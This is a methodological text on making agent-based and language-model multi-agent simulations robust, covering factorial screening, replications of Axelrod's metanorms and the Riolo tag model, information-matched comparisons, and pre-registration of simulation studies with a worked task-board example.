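Screening in stages reduces the number of runs and false alarms. The researcher could start with only the lowest and highest value of each setting, which gives 2⁵ = 32 cells, and run five pairs in each, for a total of 320 runs. The effect of a setting on the board's benefit is the difference between the mean benefit in the 80 pairs at its low value and in the 80 at its high value, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Testing the five settings' effects and the ten two-way interactions takes 15 tests, which would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

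If only claim speed and obvious picks seem to matter, the next stage can test every combination of their four values. Sixteen cells with 15 pairs each take 480 runs, which brings the total to 800, or about a thirty-eighth of the full factorial. The second stage needs fresh seeds because the researcher chose these two settings based on results from the old seeds. Screening can miss an effect that rises and then falls between the lowest and highest values, because the results at the two ends may look alike.

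Another remedy is to fit a single model to the whole sweep:

D = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + ε

Here D is the difference between the two arms for one pair of runs, and each xᵢ is a setting, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The coefficient β₀ is the board's effect at the middle of all the ranges, βᵢ is the change in that effect as setting i rises, βᵢⱼ is the interaction between settings i and j, and ε is chance variation. With five settings there are 16 coefficients. A single test of whether they are all zero has a 5% chance of a false alarm for the entire sweep. Every run helps to estimate every coefficient, so one pair of runs at each of 200 space-filling combinations of settings, 400 runs in all, may be enough.

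A smooth formula like this one can miss a sudden jump, so the researcher should run some new combinations and check whether the model predicts their results.

### Metanorms that lasted 100 generations

Run length is also a setting, and changing it reversed the conclusion of one influential model. The political scientist Robert Axelrod published the model in 1986 to simulate how a group might maintain a norm without a central authority. Each of the 20 agents has a boldness and a vengefulness between zero and one. When an agent has an opportunity to defect, the program draws the probability that each of the other agents will see it. The agent defects if its boldness exceeds that probability. It then gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. An agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. Each punishment takes 9 points from the defector and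 2 from the punisher.

After four rounds, a new generation replaces the old one. Agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Six bits encode each agent's strategy, and each bit has a 1% chance of flipping when copied.

Agents lose points when they punish, so they do better by leaving it to others, and the norm tends to collapse. Axelrod therefore added a metanorm, which lets agents also punish anyone they catch ignoring a defection. As with punishing a defection, the offender loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. He ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each. The norm became established in all five runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

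Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, wrote their own version of the program and made 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was in place in almost every run, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Axelrod would not have discovered this by running more seeds for 100 generations, because his five runs were typical of that length. Galan and Izquierdo point out that nobody had the computing power for their test in 1986.

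They also show that the initial conditions cannot matter in the long run. Mutation can turn any population into any other in a single step, and the next generation depends only on the current one. This makes the process a type of Markov chain that eventually spends a fixed share of its time in each state, wherever it started. So a favourable start can delay the norm's collapse but can't prevent it.

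The reason for the collapse lies in how rarely defection pays once everyone punishes. Suppose each of the 19 other agents has probability s of seeing a defection. The defector gains 3 points and expects to lose 19 × 9 × s = 171s. Every other agent loses 1 point and expects to spend 2s on punishing. Agents multiply according to how well they score relative to the others, so defection pays when

(3 − 171s) − (−1 − 2s) = 4 − 169s > 0,

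which means when s is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. Boldness therefore settles near zero, and the few remaining defections are ones that hardly anybody sees. An agent that would not punish is then almost never caught. With no defections to punish, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score, and its average level drifts up and down by chance. If it drifts low enough, a bold mutant can defect without punishment, its copies take over, and the norm collapses.

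Galan and Izquierdo found that this outcome depends on several settings. With a mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, the norm collapsed much sooner and recovered less often. Frequent mutation keeps producing defectors, which makes vengefulness useful again before it drifts too far. Surprisingly, raising the reward for defection from 3 points to 10 let the norm survive in almost all runs over 200,000 generations. The threshold for profitable defection rises to 11/169, or 6.5%, so agents defect more visibly, and others more often catch those that fail to punish.

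In a single round of the original metanorms model, an agent could gain at most 3 points by defecting and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided by ten both the cost of punishing a non-punisher and the cost of being punished as one, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider the smaller costs more realistic, since people rarely scold a colleague for not complaining about a latecomer. But the change makes collapse almost inevitable, because punishing a defector still costs 2 points while being caught not punishing now costs only 0.9.

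They also tried three other rules for choosing which agents to copy. All of them favour high scores, as Axelrod intended, but the results varied widely. One rule draws two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score. Under that rule, the norm soon collapsed and almost never returned.

Galan and Izquierdo argue that a million generations can be relevant to a real group, even though its circumstances will change, because a generation in such a model has no fixed length in real time. To apply the results to a deployment, somebody has to choose that length. If a company's agents copied their most successful colleagues once a day, 100 generations would last about three months and a million would last over 2,700 years, so Axelrod's short runs would be more relevant. If the agents did so every minute, a million generations would take less than two years.

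Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues later showed in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* that the replication had an arbitrary rule of its own. When nobody defects, every score is zero and so is the standard deviation. Every agent then counts as one standard deviation above the average and leaves two copies. To keep the population at 20, Galan and Izquierdo's program deletes half of the 40 copies at random, so about a quarter of the agents in each such generation leave no surviving copies. This greatly speeds up the drift in vengefulness. Galan and Izquierdo had warned in a footnote that a different rule for this case could change the long-run results.

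Mahmoud and colleagues copied each agent once when all scores were equal and left everything else unchanged. The norm collapsed in 128 of 1,000 runs of a million generations, or 13%. They report nearly 70% for Galan and Izquierdo's version. The Monte Carlo standard error of each percentage is at most 1.5 points, but the choice of rule for equal scores, which Axelrod's article doesn't specify, changes the result by about 57 points. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that their version is closer to Axelrod's purpose, since doubling every agent doesn't favour better scores. That is a good argument for their rule, but it doesn't show which rule better describes a real group.

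Their results for mutation show why a screen with only two values can fail. The norm never collapsed at a mutation rate of 0.01%, collapsed in 80% of runs at about 0.5%, and collapsed in 13% at Axelrod's 1%. Testing only the lowest and highest of these rates would have missed the peak. The peak is uncertain because most rates had only ten runs, and eight collapses in ten are compatible with a true collapse rate from 44% to 97%. The result at the lowest rate may also depend on run length. Mahmoud and colleagues did 50 runs of 400,000 generations at that rate. Each run contained only about 4,800 mutations, compared with about 1.2 million in a million generations at Axelrod's rate.

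### Cooperation that depended on an equals sign

Smaller details than a mutation rate can determine a result. In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) rebuilt a model of cooperation that Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod had published in 2001. Each of its 100 agents has a tag and a tolerance, both numbers between zero and one. In every generation, each agent has a set number of random meetings with other agents, called pairings. It donates to the other agent if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. The donor loses 0.1 points and the recipient gains 1.

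To produce the next generation, the program compares each agent with another chosen at random and copies the one with the higher score. Each copy has a 10% chance of getting a new random tag and a 10% chance of a small change in tolerance. With three pairings per generation, 73.6% of meetings led to a donation. Riolo and his co-authors concluded that agents can sustain cooperation by donating to others with sufficiently similar tags, even if no agent ever returns a favour.

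Edmonds and Hales made 30 runs of 30,000 generations for each combination of settings. With three or more pairings, their results were almost identical to the published ones. With two pairings, they found donations in 42.6% of meetings, compared with 4.3% in the original. They then built a second version of the program, which also gave 42.6%, so a programming error in the first was an unlikely explanation. If they had checked only three pairings, they would have reported a successful replication.

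The cause was that the original description does not specify what happens when two agents have the same score. Edmonds and Hales tried three rules: choose one of the two at random, keep the current agent, or copy its randomly chosen opponent. Keeping the current agent reproduced the published results.

| Version of the model | Donation rate with two pairings | Donation rate with three pairings |
|---|---|---|
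| Published results | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Ties broken at random | 42.6% | 73.7% |
| Current agent kept in a tie | 4.4% | 73.7% |
| Opponent copied in a tie | 49.6% | 73.7% |
| Donation only if the difference is strictly less than the tolerance | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Small noise in copied tags, ties broken at random | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Tolerance fixed at zero, ties broken at random | 65.4% | 75.3% |
| Tolerance fixed at zero, current agent kept in a tie | 0.0% | 0.0% |

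Edmonds and Hales found a more serious problem when they changed "at most" to "strictly less than" in the donation rule. Donation fell to zero for every number of pairings and every cost they tried, including those where it had been above 70%. The two rules differ only when the difference between two tags exactly equals the tolerance. This happens constantly in the model because copies inherit their parent's tag exactly, whereas it would almost never happen with random numbers. Two clones' tags differ by zero, so if their tolerance is also zero, they must donate to each other under the original rule and can never do so under the strict one.

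The cooperation therefore came almost entirely from clones helping clones. To confirm this, Edmonds and Hales added a very small amount of noise to each tag during copying, so that relatives had similar but not identical tags. With three pairings, donation fell from 73.7% to 4.0%. It should have survived if similarity were enough, as the original article had claimed. Edmonds and Hales narrowed the conclusion to groups of agents that can copy themselves exactly and have no choice about donating to their clones.

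Modellers call such a result an artefact, meaning that it comes from an incidental choice in the model or code, not from the mechanism under study. Agreement across seeds does not guard against artefacts, because every run contains the same incidental choice. Thirty thousand runs of the original program would have estimated its donation rate very precisely, but all of them would have used the same rules for donating and for ties.

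### Checks that can expose a shared artefact

Independent reimplementation works best when the second programmer has never seen the original code and works only from the written description. The programmer then has to choose how to fill any gaps in the description, and the two programs may disagree as a result. Researchers should compare the programs over a whole range of settings, as the results with two pairings show. When the programs disagree, the researcher learns which unstated choice matters and can test the alternatives. Philosophers of science call a finding robust if it holds across several such versions, though versions that share an assumption can still share an error.

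An ablation removes one component of a mechanism to see whether the result depends on it. Edmonds and Hales did this by fixing every tolerance at zero in a model meant to demonstrate the value of tolerance. With ties broken at random and at least three pairings, donation stayed above 75%, so tolerance was unnecessary for cooperation at those settings.

But an ablation changes one thing at a time and can miss interactions. When the program kept the current agent in a tie, the same ablation reduced donation to zero, which would have suggested that tolerance was essential. This is probably because, with zero tolerance and no clones, nobody donates at first, so all scores are equal, every agent stays in place and clones can't form. When ties are broken at random, some agents leave two copies by luck, and those copies start donating to each other. Chance drift therefore starts cooperation in this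 model, whereas in Axelrod's it destroys the norm. An ablation is more trustworthy if the researcher repeats it under each plausible version of the other rules.

A placebo version of a mechanism keeps everything except the part that is supposed to work. For the task board, it could be a board with the right number of claims attached to random tasks. Agents would spend as long reading it and would rule out as many tasks, but they would learn nothing about what the others were doing. In the simple program, this board should be useless. Language models are less predictable, and seeing any board might prompt them to choose less obvious tasks. If the placebo board reduced repeated work by 10 points and the real one by 13, accurate claims would account for only 3 of the 13 points.

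Researchers should also vary the order in which agents act. In the task-board program, finished tasks leave the list at the end of each round, as though all the agents had worked simultaneously. If the agents instead took turns and each finished task left the list at once, no agent could repeat another's work, with or without the board, and the board's 13-point benefit would disappear. Real agents start and finish at different times, so neither version matches them exactly. Running both shows how much of the benefit depends on agents working at the same time.

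### Equal information in every arm

A mechanism can also appear to improve coordination when it only gives the agents more information. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, argue that many comparisons of language-model teams have this flaw. If a team has a search tool, extra documents or a longer shared transcript and the single agent doesn't, the extra information alone may explain the team's better score.

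Their argument starts from a mathematical result. Let E be all the information that enters a system from outside, such as the user's request and the output of tools, and let Y be the correct answer. The agents pass messages to one another, and the last agent takes an action A, with a loss ℓ(A, Y) that measures how bad the action is. Then

E[ℓ(A, Y)] ≥ V(E),

where the left side is the team's average loss and V(E) is the lowest average loss that an ideal decision-maker could achieve by using E directly. The proof rests on the fact that messages between agents are built from E and random choices, so they cannot contain anything about Y that E lacks. Ao and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison should give every arm the same outside information and the same capacity for the messages that reach the final decision.

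In their experiments, a model answered 200 questions about an invented set of facts and got 24.3% right without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one. If only one arm of an experiment had the tool, researchers could easily mistake this 58-point gap for the benefit of using a team.

Ao and colleagues also gave a single model 200 multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge test, and it got 90.7% right. When they passed the task along a chain of agents, accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents and 22.5% with five (guessing would get 25%). This comparison doesn't meet their own standard, because the later agents couldn't see the question. It measures how much information is lost as messages pass along a chain, not how a team performs when every member has the same information.

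Ao and colleagues also compared adding a second reference source with consulting the same source twice. A model that consulted one source once scored 87.2%. Adding a different source raised the score to 89.8%, but consulting the first source again gave the same result, so the comparison doesn't show that the new information helped. Their margins of error treat thousands of answers as independent, although there were only 200 questions, so the 2.6-point gain may not carry over to other questions.

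A small test of reviewing is closer to the theory. An agent assigned service tasks from incomplete reports and was right in five of eight cases. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right, while a reviewer that could read the full records got all eight. Eight cases would normally be too few to show much, but Ao and colleagues calculated that no reviewer could have improved on the agent's decisions from the reports alone.

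The mathematical result is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Ao and colleagues draw. They write that many reported gains should count as gains from altered information unless the experiment controls for it. But V(E) is defined for an ideal decision-maker, and a real language model overlooks details and makes mistakes in long documents. A single model and a team can both fall short of the ideal, and the proof doesn't establish which does worse. Splitting a long document among several agents might improve the answer without adding any information, so the cause of a gain is unknown without that control. The result also covers only the quality of the final decision, not the time agents save by working in parallel.

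Experiments that hold information more nearly equal have so far found little benefit from teams. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) compared a language model that delegates searches to other agents with set-ups that don't delegate. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy. When a question needed facts that the delegating model did not know, letting the same model use the tools directly worked much better. The causes included distorted search requests and findings lost between agents.

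In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) set out to meet the standard that Ao and colleagues had proposed. They wrongly describe it as a theorem, when it was a methodological remark. They compared five ways of organising agents on 100 forecasting questions, using the same model, tools and prompt templates. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two of the five differed significantly. The three pairs they call suggestive had p-values of about 0.08, which would miss the 5% level even without a correction.

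The match was also incomplete, because a pipeline of three agents used about 3.6 times as many tokens as three agents working independently. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov let the totals vary because, they argued, some forms of organisation naturally need more computation. That is reasonable for a buyer, who pays for the whole system, as long as the costs appear next to the scores. It is less suitable for finding out why one arrangement works better, since the extra computation might have the same effect in any arrangement.

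Many coordination mechanisms work by sharing information among agents, so the control arm cannot have all the same information. A task board, for example, shows agents what other agents have claimed, and a control arm with the same knowledge would in effect have a task board too. The researcher should give both arms the same outside inputs, including task descriptions, tools and computing budget, and treat the claims as the mechanism under test. Further arms can then vary what the agents learn from one another. Sarkar did this by adding a record of finished tasks to a system of locks. The locks were the same in both arms, so the fall in repeated work came from knowing which tasks were already done.

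## Fixing the design and the predictions before the main runs

Sweeps, ablations and alternative rules show how far a result depends on the details of a program, but they also give the researcher more results to choose from. Pre-registration limits that choice by putting the plan on public record. The practice is familiar from clinical trials, where researchers must register the plan before the first patient receives treatment. With a simulation, however, a researcher can run the program many times before registering anything.

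### Choices that stay open after the first results

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, list practices that can bias a simulated comparison of statistical methods, and most of them apply equally to coordination mechanisms. If the task board does worse than its designer hoped, the designer can shorten the task list so that agents collide more often and the board has more collisions to prevent. If a central scheduler does better than the board, the designer can drop the scheduler from the comparison, or tune the board carefully and leave the scheduler at its default settings.

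Switching the outcome measure is just as easy. In the runs described at the beginning, agents with the board repeated less work, but twelve of them were idle in the last round, while agents without it were always busy. A researcher could plausibly present either repeated work or idle time as the natural measure of a team's efficiency.

The rule for when to stop adding runs also affects the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the board has no effect, and the researcher tests for a difference after every five pairs of runs, stops at the first significant result and gives up after 50 pairs. The chance of a false alarm is then about 19%, compared with 5% for a single test at the end.

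Excluding failed runs can hide a mechanism's worst fault. In the earlier example of a board whose claims never expired, leaving out the five stalled runs would lower the average from 19.9 rounds to 11 and remove all evidence of the stalling.

Language-model agents add further choices, such as the model, the wording of the prompt and the treatment of refused answers. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Vaccaro varied the model family, the prompt, the questions, the handling of outliers and other details, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. Some of that spread must be chance, since the highest and lowest of 2,430 estimates will always differ somewhat. But a researcher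 could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

Pawel and colleagues point out that changing the scenarios is a normal way to learn how a method works. The harm comes from reporting only the favourable ones. Reviewers can catch some of this by asking about a competing method that was left out, but they cannot know that researchers switched their outcome measure.

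### How a useless method came to look superior

To show how much difference these choices can make, Pawel and colleagues invented a sensible-sounding regression method, AINET, that they had no reason to expect would outperform the established elastic net on the data in their study. Doctors use regression models to predict, say, which patients will develop a disease. The elastic net shrinks the weights of all the predictors to avoid fitting noise. AINET first uses a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to estimate how important each predictor is, and then shrinks the weights of the less important ones more.

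The study's protocol, uploaded to a public repository, listed four methods to compare: logistic regression, the elastic net, the adaptive elastic net, and the random forest. The scenarios combined four sample sizes from 100 to 5,000, four ratios of disease cases to predictors, four degrees of correlation between predictors, and three disease rates. Removing combinations that called for too few or too many predictors left 128 of the 192.

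The main outcome was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for disease, 0 for none). A pilot with 100 repetitions per scenario indicated that 2,000 per scenario would keep the Monte Carlo standard error at or below 0.0001, so the full study generated 256,000 data sets.

In the registered analysis, AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net and showed no systematic advantage over logistic regression or the random forest. In the scenarios that Pawel and colleagues plot, it consistently beat only the adaptive elastic net.

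Then they started to cheat. They first changed the simulated data, adding a non-linear effect and scenarios in which only a few predictors mattered. AINET now beat logistic regression in those scenarios when there were also few cases per predictor. It still had little or no advantage over the elastic net, so they removed the elastic net from the comparison, with the excuse that a simpler method, a more flexible one and one of similar flexibility were enough for a fair test. Finally, they reported only the results for few cases per predictor, a choice they could justify by describing AINET as a method for data with many variables. In the remaining results, AINET looked like an improvement on well-established methods.

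The false impression came from leaving out the elastic net, the one competitor that could show whether AINET's new component contributed anything. Chance played almost no part. With 2,000 repetitions per scenario, AINET's advantage over logistic regression in the new scenarios was a real property of the program, and fresh seeds would have reproduced it. A study of the task board would mislead readers in the same way if it left out an unsuccessful comparison with the placebo board.

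The demonstration shows that such choices are enough to make a useless method look good. It does not show how often this happens, since Pawel and colleagues set out to produce the result. They say that deliberate misuse is far from the norm.

### The ADEMP-PreReg template

A registration limits these choices only if it is specific. Siepe and colleagues provide a form for simulation studies called ADEMP-PreReg, with questions, explanations and example answers. It follows a structure that Morris, White and Crowther proposed in 2019: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. The form was published with a review of 100 psychology articles, which shows where authors tend to be vague.

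Under aims, the researcher states what the study is meant to find out. Of the reviewed studies, 94% gave an aim, but often only to evaluate a method's performance. "To evaluate the task board" would be equally uninformative. The researcher could instead write "to estimate how much the board reduces repeated work in teams of 40", so that readers know which result to look for.

The data-generating mechanism is the procedure that produces the simulated data, including the value of every setting and how the study combines them. For a coordination experiment, this means the agents, the tasks and all the rules, including how the program breaks ties. Almost all the reviewed studies (95%) listed their values, but in 83% the researchers had picked the values themselves, and only 15% had estimated them from real data. Researchers therefore also have to justify these values on the form, and for the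 task board's one-in-ten chance of forgetting, the justification is only that it was a guess.

An estimand is the quantity a study tries to estimate. In simulations of statistical methods, the researcher sets the true value and can check whether a method recovers it. The estimand of a coordination experiment is a property of the model, such as the average difference in repeated work over infinitely many runs, and its true value isn't known in advance. Estimands were missing or unclear in 20% of the reviewed studies, though this figure is rough because the reviewers agreed with one another least often on this item.

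Methods are the procedures being compared, which in a coordination experiment are the arms. In 24% of the studies, only one method was evaluated, so there was often nothing to compare its performance with. The entry should also include how much tuning each method will get.

Performance measures are the summaries a study uses to judge its methods, such as an average error or a failure rate. They were unclear in 10% of the studies. Only 19% reported whether every method had produced a result in every repetition. Siepe and colleagues warn that a method may fail on the hardest data sets. If the researcher drops those data sets for that method alone, its average improves because it now covers only the easier ones.

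The form also covers the number of repetitions and the software. Readers could not obtain the code for 64% of the studies, and only 2% described their software environment in full.

When Pawel and colleagues registered their protocol, no platform catered for simulation studies. The Center for Open Science (COS), a non-profit, has since added the ADEMP-PreReg form to its Open Science Framework registry. Its developers explain in COS's *Introducing the Simulation Studies Preregistration Template* that general forms either lack detail about simulations or ask about irrelevant things such as questionnaires and demographics. Vaccaro's template has further entries that researchers need when they simulate with language models: the exact model version and date of access, the prompts word for word, the limit on retries, and the treatment of refused or malformed answers.

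### A registration for the task board

Suppose a company with 20 coding agents plans to expand the team to 40 and wants to know whether a board would be worth having. The researcher uses the earlier, messier version of the program, with its unequal tasks and agents. The registration could be as short as this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Estimate how much a shared board reduces repeated work in a team of 40 agents |
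| Program | The version whose files match a published fingerprint |
| Arms | The same agents and tasks, with and without the board |
| Sweep | Teams of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents with lists of 100, 200 and 400 tasks, in all 12 combinations. The main test uses 40 agents and 200 tasks, and the other 11 combinations are exploratory |
| Seeds | 50 per combination, shared by both arms and drawn after registration, for a total of 1,200 runs. No further runs after the results are known |
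| Primary outcome | The percentage of all pieces of work that repeat a task another agent has done, compared within each seed and reported with a 95% interval |
| Smallest effect of interest | A reduction of 3 percentage points |
| Crashed and stalled runs | A run still unfinished after 100 rounds counts as stalled and stays in the analysis. If the computer itself fails, the researcher repeats the run on the same seed and lists the incident |
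| Prediction | A reduction of 20 to 28 points |
| Failure | The whole interval lies below 3 points, or the board stalls in three or more of its 50 main-test runs |

The prediction comes from arithmetic on the simple version of the program. Without the board, 40 agents usually need seven rounds to finish 200 tasks. That makes 280 pieces of work, of which 80, or 28.6%, are repeats. An occasional eighth round raises the average to about 29%. A similar calculation gives 5% or 6% repeats with the board, so the expected reduction is about 24 percentage points. The band extends four points either way because the arithmetic leaves out differences in task length and working speed.

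A result can reach the smallest effect of interest and still fall outside the predicted band. If the board reduced repeated work by 15 points, the company would have a reason to consider it, but the prediction would be wrong. The researcher would have misunderstood something about large teams and should not guess what happens with 80 agents. If the researcher had registered only that "the board will help", the same result would have looked like a successful prediction.

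The main test deliberately uses a setting that the researcher has not yet run. Pilot runs with 20 agents showed a reduction of about 13 points. A prediction of 13 points for 20 agents would almost certainly have been correct, because another 50 seeds of the same program will give nearly the same average.

Stalled runs need their own failure rule because waiting agents repeat no work, so the primary outcome would miss them.

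### Pilot runs and amendments

Pilot runs are trial runs for finding bugs, choosing a time limit and estimating how much results vary. They may shape the design in any way, as long as the researcher discloses them and keeps them out of the main analysis. The main runs also need new seeds. Pawel and colleagues point out that a larger study that reuses the pilot's seed starts by regenerating the pilot's data, so a lucky pilot would be counted in the main result.

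Researchers should disclose how much piloting they did. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries 15 prompts before registering one. Piloting like this is often a legitimate part of developing an experiment, but the researcher may have chosen that prompt because it produced the expected pattern. Readers can allow for that possibility if they know about the other 14 prompts.

An amendment is a dated, disclosed change to the registration. Siepe and colleagues made one in the study that illustrates their form, increasing the number of repetitions because the registered number did not guarantee enough precision in the worst case. If the task-board researcher discovered after registering that finished tasks sometimes stay on the list, the amendment would describe the bug and the correction, give the date, and state which results the researcher had already seen.

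How much the change matters depends on what the researcher had already seen. If no main run had started, the amended registration is as good as the original. If the researcher found the bug while investigating a disappointing result, the search was a response to the data, and a pleasing result might never have prompted it. In simulation, as in few other sciences, the researcher can fix this by registering the corrected program, drawing new seeds and repeating the whole experiment. The paper should then report both sets of results.

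Pawel and colleagues also suggest blinding, a standard procedure in particle physics. Someone shuffles the labels of the arms, and the analyst makes all decisions about exclusions and measures before learning which arm is which. Blinding would probably fail with the task board, because an analyst who sees 5% repeats in one arm and 29% in the other can guess which had the board. It is more useful for comparing two mechanisms of similar strength.

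### Simulations that run in private before registration

A researcher could still run the entire experiment in private, adjust it until the task board wins, and then register the successful version as a prediction. Pawel and colleagues concede that requiring a protocol cannot prevent this. It is most tempting when runs are cheap. With coding agents at $1,000 a run, the task board experiment's 1,200 runs would cost $1.2 million, which few researchers could afford twice. So when a simulation is expensive, registration is better evidence that the prediction came before the results.

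One remedy is a public commit history, the dated log of changes that programmers keep for their files. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a study of altering AI agents' behaviour through their internal activity, used dated registrations, each committed before the paid experiment it governed. The registrations stated what would follow from a null or unfavourable result, and a ledger links each registered rule to the resulting verdict. The researchers say they would have preferred to avoid two of the verdicts, which is some evidence that the rules constrained their conclusions.

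A commit date by itself is weak proof of when a registration was written. Git takes the date from the author's own computer, and the author can change it or rewrite the history later. A registry or public archive that assigns its own date is more reliable. Even a genuine date proves only that the registration came before the published runs, and there may have been earlier, unpublished runs.

Researchers cannot choose lucky seeds if the seeds are drawn after registration from a source they do not control. For example, the registration could name the date of a national lottery draw and include a rule for turning the winning numbers into seeds. This matters most when there are few runs. If two mechanisms perform equally well, a researcher who tries 20 batches of five seeds has about a 40% chance of finding a batch in which the favoured mechanism wins by a statistically significant margin. With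 50 or more pairs per setting, new seeds offer little protection against private runs, because a scenario that suited the board in those runs will probably suit it under any seeds. AINET's advantage in the altered scenarios would likewise have survived new seeds.

A third party can run the registered program and publish every result, which rules out discarded runs and invented dates. According to Siepe and colleagues, *Meta-Psychology* and the *Biometrical Journal* already rerun parts of submitted simulations, though only to check that the code reproduces the results. Running the program as registered doesn't stop authors from trying many settings privately beforehand and registering only the favourable ones. Letting the third party choose some of the settings after registration, within limits the authors state in advance, would be more effective. If the authors claim that the board helps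 teams of 5 to 40 agents, the third party might pick 33 agents and 270 tasks. This could expose a claim that holds only at a few selected settings, with little risk to one that is broadly true.

In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) recommend the simpler measure of stating in the protocol how much preliminary simulation has already taken place. They include this in a list of essential protocol items. Nobody can check the statement, but authors who had run everything beforehand would have to lie in writing to hide it, and most would probably rather disclose it.

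### Whether registration is worth the trouble

Critics of registration argue that exploration is often more valuable than confirmation. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the debate as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic points to a study of a multilingual language model that found unexpected patterns in how knowledge transfers between languages, and asks how anyone could have predicted them. If registered work gains prestige, supervisors may steer students towards safe hypotheses. People who publicly commit to a prediction may also defend it harder. The other philosopher replies that exploratory work need not be registered and that plans can change if researchers disclose the changes.

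One of the sceptic's examples supports a looser form of registration. Ann and Bob both expect a certain technique to beat its rivals, and both find that another technique wins. Ann reports the result but claims she predicted it. Bob keeps looking for data sets until his favourite wins. Bob does more damage because he hides a true result. If registration let Ann relabel her finding as exploratory, she could still report it and would have no reason to misdescribe it.

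Such labels are almost unknown in simulation research. Lange and colleagues examined 115 biostatistics articles that tested methods on simulated or real data, and none described any part of its research as exploratory or confirmatory. Only one stated hypotheses, although many reported that results were "as expected". In 92% of the articles, the authors evaluated a method they had proposed in the same article. Lange and colleagues argue that such evaluations are almost always exploratory, because the authors favour their own method and have usually developed it on similar data.

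By that standard, much of the work on coordination mechanisms is also exploratory, including Sarkar's test of his own record-keeping system. The standard seems right as a default, but it may be too strict to apply in every case. Researchers who register a risky prediction about their own mechanism, in settings chosen by someone else, have given it a real chance to fail. Lange and colleagues allow for exceptions and describe exploration and confirmation as two ends of a continuum.

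*Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study*, a preprint by Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues announced in February 2026, argues that registration mainly reduces uncertainty about which conditions the researchers considered and why. Late studies of established methods tend to benefit more from this than early studies of new ones. The preprint also favours Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist. Søgaard and colleagues would instead limit registration to confirmatory work in areas where false positives could do serious harm. For the task board, both criteria favour registering when the company is about to rely on a simulation to reorganise 40 agents, because the design is settled by then and a mistake would be serious. Registration would be a nuisance earlier, while the designer is still deciding how claims should expire.

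Another objection, that open code makes registration unnecessary because anyone can rerun a simulation with other settings, is strongest for simulations that are inexpensive to run. Søgaard and colleagues consider registration less urgent in fields where replication is easy. A sceptical reader with the AINET code could put the elastic net back into the comparison and discover the problem within a day or so. But someone has to do it, and most of the studies in the psychology review had no code available. Few readers could afford to repeat an experiment with teams of language models, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by then. Open code therefore helps most where private runs are easiest to hide, leaving registration most useful where reruns are too expensive. A rerun also cannot recover what the researchers predicted, which matters if they claim to understand the mechanism well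 enough to forecast its effects.

Evidence that registration improves research comes mainly from other fields. Vaccaro cites studies in which registered experiments reported smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. Registration may explain the difference by curbing selective reporting, but researchers who register may also work more carefully or test more doubtful ideas. Pawel and colleagues say it is unclear whether the benefit extends to simulations. The drawbacks are better known. *Reproducibility* (2025), which calls for AI conferences and journals to require registration, cites a survey in which researchers reported more stress and longer projects but still recommended the practice.

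Registration cannot repair a bad model. If Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod had registered their prediction that similarity sustains cooperation, it would have held in every seed, because the registered program would have included the equals sign in the donation rule. The task-board researcher could predict a reduction of 24 points, obtain it, and still mislead the company, whose agents might spend most of their time waiting for locks, as Cursor's did. A registered success could make the company more confident than it should be. The researcher can reduce that danger by listing in the registration what the program leaves out, starting with the time agents spend reading the board and waiting for one another.

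## Tests of agent populations whose predictions were fixed in advance

Three studies from 2026 recorded predictions about groups of language-model agents before the main runs, but the records are not equally strong. For *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) recorded the predictions, success criteria and decision rules in a public Git history before the runs they applied to. Wu and Xiao entered their predictions in a dated internal log and call them registered, but acknowledge that the registration was not independent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say they wrote their predictions before the experiment, but they used no registry and published the predictions in the same repository as their code.

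### The population at which gossip stops working

Wu and Xiao wanted to predict, before paying for a large run, whether a mechanism that works in a small group will still work in a large one. They write its effect in a population of N agents as

E(N) = Σ qⱼ(N) × Δⱼ(N) + interactions.

E(N) is the difference in behaviour between a population with the mechanism and a matched one without it. Each j is a route by which the mechanism can influence a decision, qⱼ is the share of decisions that the route reaches, and Δⱼ is the change in behaviour when it reaches one. Researchers can often work out qⱼ from the program's code. To measure Δⱼ for a language model, they have to give the model single decisions and see what it does.

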